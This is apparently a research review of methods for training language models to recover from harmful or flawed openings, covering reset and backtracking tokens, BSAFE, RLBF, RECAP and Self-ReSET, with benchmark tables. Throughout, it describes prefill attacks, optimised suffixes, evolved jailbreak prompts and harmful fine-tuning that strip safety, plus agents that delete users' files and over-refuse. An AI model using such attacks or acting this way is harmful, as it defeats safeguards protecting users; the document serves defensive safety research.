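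### Longer openings and attacks aimed at the defence

An attacker might get around a defence trained on harmful openings of up to 100 tokens by using longer ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with recovery examples. When its response was prefilled with a 500-token harmful opening, the model refused between 47% and 61% of requests on four benchmarks, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary chat model.

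If the training used the original range of $k$, the model was recovering at five times the greatest depth in its training. That is better than one would expect if it had only memorised how to refuse within the first 100 tokens. But recovery was much less reliable than at short depths, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this kind of training only moves the point of failure further into the response. Because they again counted refusals by keyword, some of the other responses may have been harmless. Their own competing method, reinserting the assistant header, did better than recovery training on this test.

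They also confirmed the weakness to rewritten requests that Yuan and colleagues had found. When a search program evolved the prompts, attacks succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained Gemma and 92% against the ordinary one. Zhao and colleagues saw an improvement on the same kind of attack with the smaller Gemma model, so the benefit depends on the model or on details of the test.

None of these experiments tests recovery against an attack optimised to prevent it. The suffix searches had access to the trained model, but they still optimised for the usual agreeable opening, which recovery training makes less useful. Some newer tests are even closer to the training data. For example, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts half of its training examples from flawed reasoning, and uses the same procedure to generate the openings for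 training and evaluation.

Yuan and colleagues tried one attack designed around DeRTa. They prefilled the response with text that apologised and then promised to answer anyway, which might work on a model that had learned only to say "sorry". The model stayed safe on every request. This rules out a very simple exploit, but the test used one fixed template, and a determined attacker would revise the text after each failure. Yuan and colleagues also say that their method doesn't eliminate the risk from adaptive attacks.

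### What survives later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a released model for their own purposes, which can weaken its safety even when the new data is harmless. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their recovery-trained model in this way and then sent it harmful requests without a prefill.

| Later fine-tuning data | Harmful responses, original chat model | Harmful responses, recovery-trained model |
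|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

Recovery training helped considerably when the new data was harmless, but a simpler remedy gave much of the same benefit. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps of training on summaries, the original model went on to answer only 3.8% of harmful requests. After training on deliberately harmful data, the recovery-trained model answered fewer of these requests than the original did, but still more than half.

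Zhang and colleagues found that a model can quickly lose most of its ability to recover. When they fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on the harmless Alpaca instructions, its refusal rate after a 100-token harmful opening fell from 90% to 10% in 50 steps. The models and training settings differ, but the two findings are compatible. A model can keep refusing plain requests from the first word after it has largely lost the ability to stop partway through an answer, so a developer who tests a fine-tuned model only with plain requests could miss the loss.

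## Should a recovering model discard what it wrote, and what if it has already acted?

If a model starts a harmful response and then recovers by refusing, the harmful opening stays on the user's screen. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to discard the opening. (This is not the Zhang group that tested long prefills.) When a response becomes unsafe, the model writes a special reset token and begins a new response. The serving software deletes everything up to and including that token, so the user sees only the second attempt.

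The unsafe text stays in the model's context during the second attempt, which may help the model avoid repeating the mistake. The idea behind the method is that it may be easier for a model to judge a partly written response than to prevent every harmful one in advance.

### Training a model to start again

Each training record needs a safe response $r$ and an unsafe response $h$ to the same request. Safety datasets often contain both, because annotators compare several samples, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning discards the unsafe one. Zhang and colleagues cut the unsafe response at random points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the opening unsafe. The supervised loss is then

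$$-\log \pi_\theta(\text{reset}, r \mid x, h_{\le k}) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x).$$

The first term is Qi and colleagues' recovery loss with one extra token, and the second is an ordinary refusal example. Qi and colleagues drew $k$ at random, so some of their openings contained nothing harmful yet. The classifier here ensures that each opening contains some harm for the model to recognise.

The preference stage uses two kinds of pair. In the first, the preferred response starts unsafely, resets and then answers safely, while the rejected one is the complete unsafe response. Both start with the same unsafe text, so the pair trains only the choice between resetting and continuing. The second kind discourages needless resets. The preferred response is safe throughout, and the rejected one starts with part of that safe response, resets and then gives the unsafe response.

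Zhang and colleagues trained the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B on 12,260 pairs of general conversation and 1,367 safety pairs. The control models had the same data without backtracking. The first four rows below show results on 1,033 harmful prompts from four public sets, where Llama Guard 2 judged the responses. All rows except the first describe models after the preference stage.

| Unsafe responses | Gemma, control | Gemma, reset | Llama, control | Llama, reset |
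|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the supervised stage only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| After the preference stage | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| One random sample per prompt | 25.2% | 7.6% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| At least one of ten samples | Over 80% | 39% | 66% | 16% |
| Harmful prefill | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| Optimised suffix | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Suffix optimised to prevent resets | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |
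| Prompts evolved by a search program | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |

The supervised stage achieved little because the models rarely used the new token. After that stage, Gemma reset on 2.4% of the harmful prompts and Llama on 0.2%. After preference training, the rates were 60.6% and 49.9%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell slightly for Gemma, from 5.20 to 4.96, and rose for Llama, from 6.68 to 7.12.

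Resetting on half the prompts is much more than necessary, since the control models gave unsafe answers to at most 11% of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these false positives. The design of the pairs may contribute. In the second kind of pair, the rejected response resets and then ends with an unsafe answer, so training can lower the loss by making that answer less likely without making the reset less likely. Zhang and colleagues mention pairs in which both endings are safe, but didn't try them.

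On the harmful prompts, the extra resets would make users wait about one second longer on average for the first visible token, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely during generation removed most of this slowdown with similar safety, but making it much less likely doubled the share of unsafe responses. The models almost never reset on ordinary prompts.

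Unlike the recovery methods described earlier, this one was tested against an attack optimised to prevent recovery. The attack did slightly worse than an ordinary suffix against Gemma and slightly better against Llama, despite using about four times the computing time. This is encouraging, but the optimised attack wasn't the strongest one tested. Evolved prompts that took no account of the defence succeeded more often against both models. The protection also depends on the provider controlling the reset token, so it doesn't apply when people run the model's weights themselves.

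None of this shows that discarding the text is better than leaving it in place. Unlike the controls, the reset models both practised recovery and had their first attempts deleted, and no third group recovered from the same openings with the text left in place. Yuan and colleagues found that their models almost always refused before giving a harmful step, so deletion would remove little of importance. Deletion would matter more for a model that recovers only after its response has become clearly harmful.

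### Deleting only the offending passage

Starting again is wasteful when a model has written pages of correct code and then one offensive comment. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the offending passage. The model writes a backtrack token, copies the passage, writes a second token followed by a safe version, and then continues. In one of their examples, an answer about good leaders includes the sentence "He is smart and confident", and the correction changes "He is" to "They are". Each safety policy can have its own backtrack token, so a provider could relax the rule on medical information for a medical researcher and keep the others.

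Replacing only the bad passage requires more detailed data than a reset does, because each record has to mark where the passage begins and ends and supply a replacement. Sel and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers with deliberate violations and corrections. The model indicates what to delete by copying the bad passage after a backtrack token, so a loss mask can't remove the copy from the training target. The model therefore does train on writing harmful text, but only after that token.

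Sel and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B on 100 prefilled responses that began helpfully and then turned toxic. The attack success rate was 52% for the instruction-tuned model, 45% for a model trained to reset and 9% for BSAFE. The test responses resembled BSAFE's training data, which gave it an advantage. They also attribute the reset method to Qi and colleagues, whose models had no reset token, and give few details of how they trained their own version. The result shows that BSAFE can handle violations in the middle of a response, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a passage instead of starting again.

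Backtrack tokens can also help preserve a model's ability to recover during later fine-tuning. Sel and colleagues used the original BSAFE model to find positions where the backtrack tokens had a combined probability above 1%. At those positions, they trained the new model to keep the original probabilities instead of learning the new text. After the model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, prefill attacks succeeded on 7.7% of 300 harmful requests, compared with 80.3% for a method that protects only the opening tokens. Whoever runs the fine-tuning has to use this objective, so it suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers.

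### Learning from the model's own errors

BSAFE's original tests of usefulness covered only mathematics, where scores barely changed. A follow-up paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), found that on ordinary chat requests, a model trained on BSAFE's data won only 28.2% of comparisons with a standard instruction-tuned model.

Their replacement, RLBF, has the model name the type of violation and state how many tokens to delete. The serving software removes that many tokens from a short buffer before they reach the user, and the model continues without copying the harmful passage.

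For BSAFE+, the supervised version of their method, Sel and colleagues take a good answer from the model they plan to train and insert a harmful passage at a plausible point. The original answer supplies the number of tokens to delete and a continuation in the model's own style. The paper's formula for the training input stops just before the inserted passage. Taken literally, this would train the model to delete text that isn't there, so the passage was presumably included in the context but excluded from the loss. The model trained on this data won 49.4% of the chat comparisons, close to parity.

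In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own responses and a second model, the critic, looks for violations in them. The reward depends on how the first model handled those violations.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No violation and no deletion | +1 |
| Violation deleted, safe and useful continuation | +1 |
| Violation deleted, poor or unsafe continuation | −0.2 |
| Harmless text deleted | −0.5 |
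| Violation left in place | −1 |

Suppose a passage has probability $p$ of being a violation, the rest of the response is safe, and the model always writes a good continuation after a deletion. The expected reward is $p - 0.5(1-p)$ for deleting the passage and $(1-p) - p$ for leaving it, so deletion is better when $p$ is above 3/7, or about 43%.

A corrected violation earns the same reward as a response that was safe throughout, so the reward does little to discourage violations that the model can reliably delete. Like the shared scores that Lambert describes, it also credits the tokens of a corrected violation.

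An ablation is consistent with this concern. When Sel and colleagues blocked the RLBF model's backtracking tokens, its attack success rate on harmful chat requests rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 22% for a model trained with reinforcement learning but without backtracking. They suggest that RLBF also teaches models to avoid harmful text in the first place, but most of the benefit seems to come from deleting such text. However, blocking the tokens puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for, so the 18% may overstate how often it would write something harmful.

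Comparing RLBF with BSAFE+ suggests that practice on a model's own errors helps most when the model has to correct text it wrote itself. When an attacker inserted harmful material in the middle of a response, the attack succeeded 3–7% of the time under both methods across five models. On plain harmful requests, where the model has to correct its own text, the success rate was 14–17% with BSAFE+ and 1–2% with RLBF. *Self-ReSET* (2026) similarly argues that expert recoveries work less well because they differ from the model's own reasoning. However, RLBF also had 550 GPU hours of reinforcement learning on top of 250 hours of supervised training, so the source of the errors wasn't the only difference.

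The critic doesn't have to be very accurate. Replacing a critic that was about 98% accurate on a small validation set with one that was 82% accurate raised the success rate on plain requests only to 2–4%.

RLBF's figures for optimised suffixes are harder to interpret. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on AdvBench and 4.3% on a second benchmark, and a version that also tried to suppress backtracking did no better. But the results table doesn't name the model, and its baselines of 65.6% and 36.5% are identical to those Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat, as are both baselines for attacks that vary the sampling settings. If Sel and colleagues took the baselines from the earlier paper, they compared different models, and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

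| Method | What the software deletes | What a training record needs | Where the unsafe text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | The whole first attempt | A safe and an unsafe response to one request | An existing preference dataset |
| BSAFE | The copied passage | Exact boundaries and a safe replacement | A larger model asked to write violations |
| BSAFE+ | A stated number of tokens | A violation type, a length and a safe continuation | A passage inserted into the model's own answer |
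| RLBF | A stated number of tokens | The same, plus a critic for new responses | Inserted passages, then the model's own errors |

The closest thing to a matched test of backtracking formats uses the same data and changes only the format. On plain harmful requests, attacks succeeded 17–22% of the time with BSAFE's copying format and 14–17% when the model instead stated how many tokens to backtrack. Stating the number also saved about 70 tokens per correction, or roughly three seconds on a hosted model.

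### When the mistake is an action

Discarding text works if the software can remove it before anyone uses it. An agent's email or deletion command takes effect as soon as the tool runs, and removing the command from the transcript doesn't reverse it. Removing it would make matters worse, because the user needs to know what happened and the agent needs a record of what to repair. *Reset* is therefore a poor pattern for agents, which need to know whether an action can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes classifying agent actions by reversibility.

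Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old backups and it deletes the current ones too. A good recovery example would show the agent stopping, restoring what it can, checking the result, and telling the user which files are gone. The mistaken command and the tool's reply would stay in the context but be excluded from the loss, and the agent would train on everything it did afterwards. This kind of example is harder to build than a harmful opening joined to a refusal, because the restore command has to work on files the agent has actually deleted, at least in a simulation.

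For an action that can't be undone, the most valuable training is the kind that prevents the mistake. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 19 open-weight models with simulated tools and found that all of them typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. It also found that 84% of the gains from safety training remained after further training for helpfulness. These results concern the decision to act and don't show what an agent does after causing harm.

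*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) is the closest safety work on what an agent should do after harm has occurred. It introduces BackBench, 50 scenarios in which an agent has to limit existing damage, for instance by recovering files, dealing with exposed personal data or stopping a malicious process. The researchers found that people's preferences among recoveries vary with the situation. A reward model trained on those preferences led to better recoveries than either the base model or a fixed rubric. This supports using human judgement to define a good recovery, but the paper doesn't compare fine-tuning data with and without recoveries.

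Work on unreliable tools comes closer to such data. *Bench2Robust* (2026) describes an earlier method, PALADIN, that inserts tool failures into training runs and annotates how to recover from them. The paper notes that PALADIN doesn't control whether the task can still be solved after a failure. This matters for safety because an agent trained only on repairable failures could learn to keep trying when it should stop and report. But recovering from a tool error is a different problem from recovering after a tool has carried out a harmful command.

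A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no controlled safety comparison of agents trained with and without recoveries from harmful actions. Such an experiment would train the same agent on the same tasks both ways, then measure how often it causes harm and how well it responds afterwards.

### Corrected actions in general agent training

Developers already correct agents' mistakes to make the agents more capable. In *GeoDisaster*, Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained a team of agents to analyse satellite images and maps of disasters. They argue that copying successful runs isn't enough, because a run can succeed after one agent makes a mistake and another repairs it. Training on the whole run would then make the mistake more likely.

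They instead examined failed runs for errors such as invalid tool calls, repeated actions and stopping too early. At each error, a teacher model proposed a different action for the same state. They kept a correction only if it passed automatic checks, including whether the tools ran successfully and the result agreed with the known answer. The agent then trained on

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s, \gamma),$$

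where $s$ is the state in which the error occurred, $\gamma$ is the agent's assignment and $a^*$ is the corrected action.

This resembles DAgger, since the states come from the learner's own runs. But a corrected action shows what the agent should have done instead of the mistake, so it is an example of recovery only if the agent had already made a mistake earlier in the run. For the agent that deleted the wrong backups, a corrected action would be to check the dates before deleting anything, which wouldn't show it how to repair the damage.

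Supervised training on the corrections raised the final-answer accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B agents from 22.9% to 82.4% and cut the share of runs with a harmful tool choice, meaning one that materially affected execution, from 93.2% to 1.4%. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 90.1%. Hasan and colleagues compared the agents before training, after supervised training and after reinforcement learning. They did not compare them with agents trained only on successful runs, so the large gain shows that the training worked but does not show that corrections work better than success-only filtering.

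Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar step in training a 314-billion-parameter language model. The developers ran a preliminary model on agent tasks, found the decisions that tended to cause failures, and created related cases. They obtained corrected actions or continuations for these cases based on the preceding history, and mixed them with complete agent runs. They then trained the final model from the pretrained checkpoint rather than from the preliminary model.

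Motif Technologies masked everything except the assistant's text during this training, which wouldn't by itself keep the assistant's earlier mistakes out of the loss. To train a specialist model for software engineering in the same project, the company kept only runs whose changes passed the tests, and removed runs that had copied the reference solution. It doesn't report how much either approach contributed.

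Both projects judge corrections mainly by whether they help complete the task, which wouldn't be enough for safety data. An agent could delete someone else's files to free up space and still produce the right answer, so a safety checker would also have to examine what the agent changed along the way.

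## Can reasoning models be trained to recover from flawed reasoning?

A mistake early in a reasoning model's chain of thought can affect everything that follows, including the final answer. In tests, these models catch such mistakes much less reliably than one would expect from how often they pause to check or revise their work.

### How an early mistake spreads

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied this with competition mathematics. They took a model's own correct solution, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and put the rest at the start of the model's reasoning. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was 94.8% accurate with the correct version and 28.5% accurate with the altered one. For Qwen3-8B,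 the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. Nearly all of the working was still right, so both models had enough correct working to find the mistake.

A model can recognise a bad train of thought and still follow it. Yang, Lee and colleagues showed models a question alongside reasoning about a different question (*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, 2025). Most models correctly classified the reasoning as irrelevant, but they tended to continue it when it was placed at the start of their own reasoning. Larger models were often worse than smaller ones at abandoning a short irrelevant opening. When the text inserted into the reasoning contained a harmful request, the smallest model in each of three families gave the fewest harmful answers. For the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the trend with size reversed when the harmful text was in the user's message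 instead, so results from one kind of attack may not predict results from the other.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in safety in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first released in October 2025. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT to several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They then repeated the test, but prefilled the other models' reasoning with the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The share of safe responses fell from 72.2% to 35.1% for the 32B model and from 57.8% to 45.1% for the 8B model. Qwen3-4B, which was trained by a different process, fell from 95.2% to 76.7%.

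Starting from another model's reasoning could also help. The 1.5B model's score rose from 14.0% to 51.1% when it continued from an opening written by the 32B model, though the 14B model's score barely changed. Peng and colleagues think the weakness arises because ordinary reinforcement learning gives these models little practice at recovering from a bad start.

### Training from a bad start

During reinforcement learning, their remedy, RECAP, prefills the model's reasoning on some prompts with an argument for the wrong response, either complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. For a user who asks how to kill a Python process, the prefill might begin with a claim that the request is unsafe. The model has to change course to earn a high reward.

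The training set has 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the harmful and harmless requests start with a 500-word prefill of flawed reasoning. The mathematics problems have no prefill, so about a fifth of the prompts have one.

The prefills come from a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each harmful request, Peng and colleagues sampled five chains of thought and used a safety classifier to pick an unsafe one. To get over-cautious reasoning, they first fine-tuned the 7B model on the harmful half of STAR-1, which taught it to refuse too much.

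For each prompt, the model being trained writes 16 continuations, each with further reasoning and a final response. Reward models look only at the request and the final response. If $R_i$ is the reward for continuation $i$, its score relative to the group is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}.$$

Leaving out a safeguard that limits the size of each update, training then moves the weights in proportion to

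$$\sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \sum_{t>\ell} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t}),$$

where $o_i$ is the whole output, including any prefill, and $\ell$ is the length of the prefill. The sum starts after token $\ell$, so this is loss masking applied to reinforcement learning.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and 4 of the 16 continuations recover. Those four each get a score of about 1.73, and the other twelve each get about −0.58. If all 16 are safe, every reward equals the mean, so the model has nothing to learn from the prompt, and the algorithm, DAPO, discards it. A model that already refuses plain requests would therefore learn little more from them. Starting it in an unsafe state avoids this problem and the exploration problem that Qi and colleagues described.

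*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses a similar design for hard problems, except that its prefills are correct partial solutions. It also masks the prefills, because training directly on text so unlike the model's own can make reinforcement learning unstable. The trained model also improves on the original problems without prefills.

Even with the prefill masked, the reasoning and the final response share a score, so a good response still rewards any unsafe reasoning the model adds before turning back. When Peng and colleagues gave a trained model harmful prefills, the first sign of reflection came in the first quarter of the reasoning it added 31.1% of the time and in the last quarter 12.0% of the time. A late recovery may be good enough if the user sees only the final response, but less so if the user can also read the reasoning.

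### What the flawed openings add

Peng and colleagues trained 8B and 14B models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The most informative baseline uses the same 5,000 prompts, rewards and algorithm, but no prefills. They also ran supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset and on two existing safety datasets, STAR-1 and SafeChain. The table gives results for the 8B model, averaged over three runs. The first four columns of scores show the percentage of safe responses, so subtracting a score from 100 gives the attack success rate. The last two show the percentage of helpful responses to harmless requests.

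| Training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, prefilled | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | Fortress, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.83 | 45.05 | 24.40 | 60.83 | 90.40 | 90.00 |
| STAR-1 | 77.00 | 59.42 | 75.50 | 78.49 | 78.40 | 86.00 |
| SafeChain | 68.05 | 60.38 | 46.60 | 65.56 | 90.40 | 84.50 |
| Supervised, same dataset | 73.48 | 57.51 | 71.60 | 74.25 | 80.00 | 82.40 |
| Reinforcement learning, no prefills | 96.81 | 79.23 | 72.90 | 68.86 | 78.00 | 82.80 |
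| RECAP | 99.68 | 98.70 | 88.75 | 86.84 | 91.87 | 91.80 |

Fortress is a set of 500 adversarial prompts that experts wrote about national security and public safety, with an accompanying harmless set. Comparing the last two rows comes closest so far to the control missing from Qi and colleagues' experiment, because the only planned difference is the flawed reasoning. Training with flawed reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 20.8% to 1.3% on prefilled requests and from 27.1% to 11.3% on WildJailbreak, which supplies no reasoning. Practice at recovering therefore helped even when the model wasn't given a flawed start.

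RECAP also beat STAR-1, but the two differ in both data and training method. Reinforcement learning without prefills did worse than STAR-1 on both sets of jailbreaks, so the switch from supervised training can't account for RECAP's lead on them.

The 14B models had similar results against attacks. The share of safe responses rose from 80.51% to 98.08% on prefilled requests and from 77.60% to 91.65% on WildJailbreak. But on plain StrongREJECT requests and on XSTest, the models trained with and without prefills had identical scores.

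The large gain in helpfulness on the 8B model is less dependable than the gain in safety. The baseline's XSTest score of 78.00 is low compared with similar runs. When Peng and colleagues replaced the graded safety reward with a pass-or-fail one, the baseline scored 89.20 and RECAP scored 95.20. Across their experiments, RECAP's advantage on XSTest ranged from zero on the 14B model to about 19 points on Qwen3-4B. Over-cautious prefills probably help, but nobody has tested them without unsafe prefills.

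Three people also rated 250 responses to check the automatic judge. They rated 82.0% of the baseline's responses and 92.8% of RECAP's as safe, close to the judge's figures. Mathematics scores held steady or rose slightly.

### Attacks unlike the training data

A model could do well on prefilled tests by learning to distrust the style of the model that wrote its training prefills. Peng and colleagues used different models to write the training and test prefills, but both models belong to the same family. They therefore trained Qwen3-4B twice, once with prefills from the usual 7B model and once with those from a small Llama model. The two versions responded safely to 90.65% and 89.88% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 80.72% for the version trained without prefills.

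RECAP also helped against disguised requests, even though its training included none. The 8B model's share of safe responses rose from 52–63% to 79–85% on requests disguised as code, depending on the disguise, and from 61% to 84% on requests that another model had rewritten. But Yuan and colleagues found that in supervised training, harmful openings alone did almost nothing against these two kinds of attack.

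Reasoning may explain some of the difference, since it lets a model work out what a disguised request means before deciding how to respond. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, the prompt obscures the name of a weapon part. Both trained models decode the name. The baseline then plans how to help, whereas the RECAP model writes that such files could be illegal and changes direction. One example can't establish the cause, but it is consistent with the higher rate of reflection on WildJailbreak prompts after RECAP (74.2%) than after ordinary reinforcement learning (43.9%).

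Two further attacks directly targeted the model's ability to recover. One supplied the whole chain of thought, so the model had to go straight to its final response. RECAP's 8B model still responded safely 98.08% of the time, compared with 70.29% for the baseline. It could therefore recover in its final response, even though its training had always left room for further reasoning. The other attack reset the reasoning and inserted the flawed opening again. After three rounds, RECAP's model responded safely 97.44% of the time and the baseline 69.65%. Both attacks were weaker than an optimised attack, which would search for the text that works best against the trained model.

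Peng and colleagues also compared RECAP with the reset method of Zhang, Chi and colleagues. The reset model responded safely to 67.51% of prefilled StrongREJECT requests and 74.00% of WildJailbreak prompts, both well below RECAP's rates. But the reset model was also trained differently, with supervised and preference training, so the comparison doesn't show whether keeping the flawed text in place is better than discarding it.

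### How many prompts should start badly?

To test different shares of flawed openings, Peng and colleagues trained the 8B model on the 2,000 harmful and harmless requests, leaving out the mathematics data. They added prefills only to the harmful requests.

| Harmful requests with a prefill | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, prefilled | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | Fortress, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
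| None | 99.04 | 87.54 | 69.15 | 71.32 | 90.40 | 92.00 |
| 25% | 99.36 | 95.21 | 67.15 | 71.92 | 96.00 | 94.40 |
| 50% | 98.72 | 96.46 | 79.25 | 80.40 | 92.00 | 94.13 |
| 75% | 99.04 | 96.81 | 85.79 | 85.18 | 91.16 | 90.40 |
| 100% | 98.72 | 97.44 | 80.40 | 82.66 | 89.80 | 88.80 |

Peng and colleagues chose 50% as the best balance of safety and helpfulness. The 75% setting was safer, by 6.5 points on WildJailbreak and 4.8 on Fortress, but it lowered helpfulness by less than a point on XSTest and by 3.7 points on Fortress. A developer who worries more about jailbreaks than about over-refusal could reasonably prefer 75%.

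The 25% row suggests that models need more training on prefills to resist jailbreaks than to recover from flawed reasoning. Using prefills on a quarter of the harmful requests cut the attack success rate on prefilled tests from 12.5% to 4.8%, but didn't lower it on either set of jailbreaks. Resistance to jailbreaks improved only when the share reached 50%.

When every harmful request in training had a prefill, scores on both sets of jailbreaks fell from their peak. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the model never learning to begin safe reasoning by itself. Harmless requests had no prefills in these runs, which could make the problem worse, because a model trained at 100% could learn that a request with no prefill is always harmless. But the 100% model matched the 50% model on plain StrongREJECT requests and did slightly better on both sets of jailbreaks, so there is little evidence that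 it begins its reasoning badly. It was also still much safer against jailbreaks than a model trained with no prefills.

Small differences in these tables may also be noise. The run without prefills scored 72.90 on WildJailbreak in the main experiment, 69.15 here and 63.40 in another ablation. The training data differed somewhat each time, but the scores vary too much to rely on gaps of a few points.

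Prefill length shows a similar pattern. As the prefill grew from 100 to 500 words, safe responses on WildJailbreak rose from 73.85% to 83.71%. At 700 words they fell to 80.55%, and helpfulness on XSTest dropped from 91.20% to 86.80%. The Fortress score, however, rose from 82.99% at 500 words to 86.45% at 700. Since the safety results are mixed, the case for 500 words rests more on helpfulness.

### Why safe openings did worse than none

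The kind of reasoning in the prefill had the largest effect in the ablations. For harmful requests from STAR-1, Peng and colleagues prefilled either the dataset's own safe reasoning or unsafe reasoning from the 1.5B model.

| Prefill during training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, prefilled | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning | 98.05 | 96.81 | 89.50 | 84.72 | 91.55 |
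| None | 97.44 | 82.42 | 63.40 | 70.87 | 92.00 |
| Safe reasoning | 71.88 | 57.83 | 33.85 | 65.87 | 96.60 |

Training with safe prefills left the model only somewhat safer than it was before any training. This makes sense because the algorithm scores each response against the others in its group. A model that already tends to follow whatever reasoning it is given will usually continue a safe opening to a safe response, so most responses earn a similarly high reward and the algorithm has little difference to learn from. At most, the model learns to finish safe reasoning it was given, which doesn't help when it has to start the reasoning itself.

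This rules out that any prefill would have helped, perhaps by making the training data more varied. It doesn't show that good examples are harmful, because the safe reasoning was excluded from the loss and the model never learned to write it. Supervised training on the same kind of reasoning, which is how STAR-1 is meant to be used, makes models considerably safer, so whether text is included in the loss can matter as much as whether it is safe.

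Together, the controls give good evidence that the flawed reasoning caused RECAP's gains, but they don't show that training on recovery is the only way to get those gains. By the end, the baseline gave safe responses to nearly all plain harmful requests, so many of its groups must have contained no failures and taught it nothing. Prefills make the same requests harder, so the model continues to fail on some of them. A baseline trained on requests that are difficult for some other reason, with a similar failure rate, would show how much of the benefit comes from recovery rather than difficulty.

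Peng and colleagues also did not train a supervised model on recoveries from the same openings. *AdvChain* (2025) uses supervised training on examples in which the reasoning drifts towards either compliance or needless refusal and then corrects itself. It reports better robustness and less over-refusal. *Beyond SFT* (2025) finds that supervised safety training gives reasoning models unstable gains and that reinforcement learning works more consistently, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Neither result shows how much of RECAP's success depends on letting the model work out its own recovery.

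### Learning from the model's own failures

RECAP's flawed openings come from another model and stay fixed throughout training, while the mistakes of the model being trained change as it learns. *Self-ReSET* collects the model's own mistakes as they happen. This is similar to DAgger, except that no expert shows the model what to do next, so it has to find a recovery by trial and reward.

While the model trains on ordinary prompts, a guard model labels the reasoning so far as safe or unsafe at each token. If two tokens in a row get an unsafe label, the program cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe point and stores this opening with the request. Later rollouts start from stored openings whenever there are any. The store holds 256 openings, and new ones replace the oldest, so they stay close to the model's current mistakes. The program never stores reasoning that began from a stored opening,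 which prevents errors from accumulating.

On 2,935 test openings, GPT-4o agreed with 94.2% of the guard's unsafe labels, but judging by the published error counts, the guard missed about a third of the unsafe openings. Most of what the model practises on is therefore really unsafe, though some kinds of mistake may never enter the store.

The researchers trained three models on 3,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning and their own reproduction of RECAP. The last two rows for each model show how often it gave a safe final response after being prefilled with unsafe reasoning that models of the same kind had produced on WildJailbreak.

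| Model and test | No prefills | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-7B: WildJailbreak | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B: Fortress | 66.4% | 69.5% | 82.4% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B: 50 unsafe tokens | 31.3% | 38.9% | 74.8% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B: full unsafe reasoning | 11.5% | 14.5% | 39.7% |
| Distilled Llama-8B: WildJailbreak | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Distilled Llama-8B: Fortress | 74.2% | 81.5% | 87.7% |
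| Distilled Llama-8B: 50 unsafe tokens | 52.8% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Distilled Llama-8B: full unsafe reasoning | 22.0% | 40.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B: WildJailbreak | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-8B: Fortress | 62.7% | 62.5% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B: 50 unsafe tokens | 56.6% | 60.4% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B: full unsafe reasoning | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

These results are less favourable to RECAP than Peng and colleagues' own. On WildJailbreak, RECAP beat ordinary reinforcement learning by about 5 points on the two distilled models but did slightly worse on Qwen3-8B. Both teams tested the Llama model, and much of the difference between their results on it comes from the ordinary reinforcement learning baseline, which scored 87.8% here and 72.9% in Peng and colleagues' experiment. The training requests here came partly from WildJailbreak's own training set, which may have left less room for the prefills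 to improve the scores.

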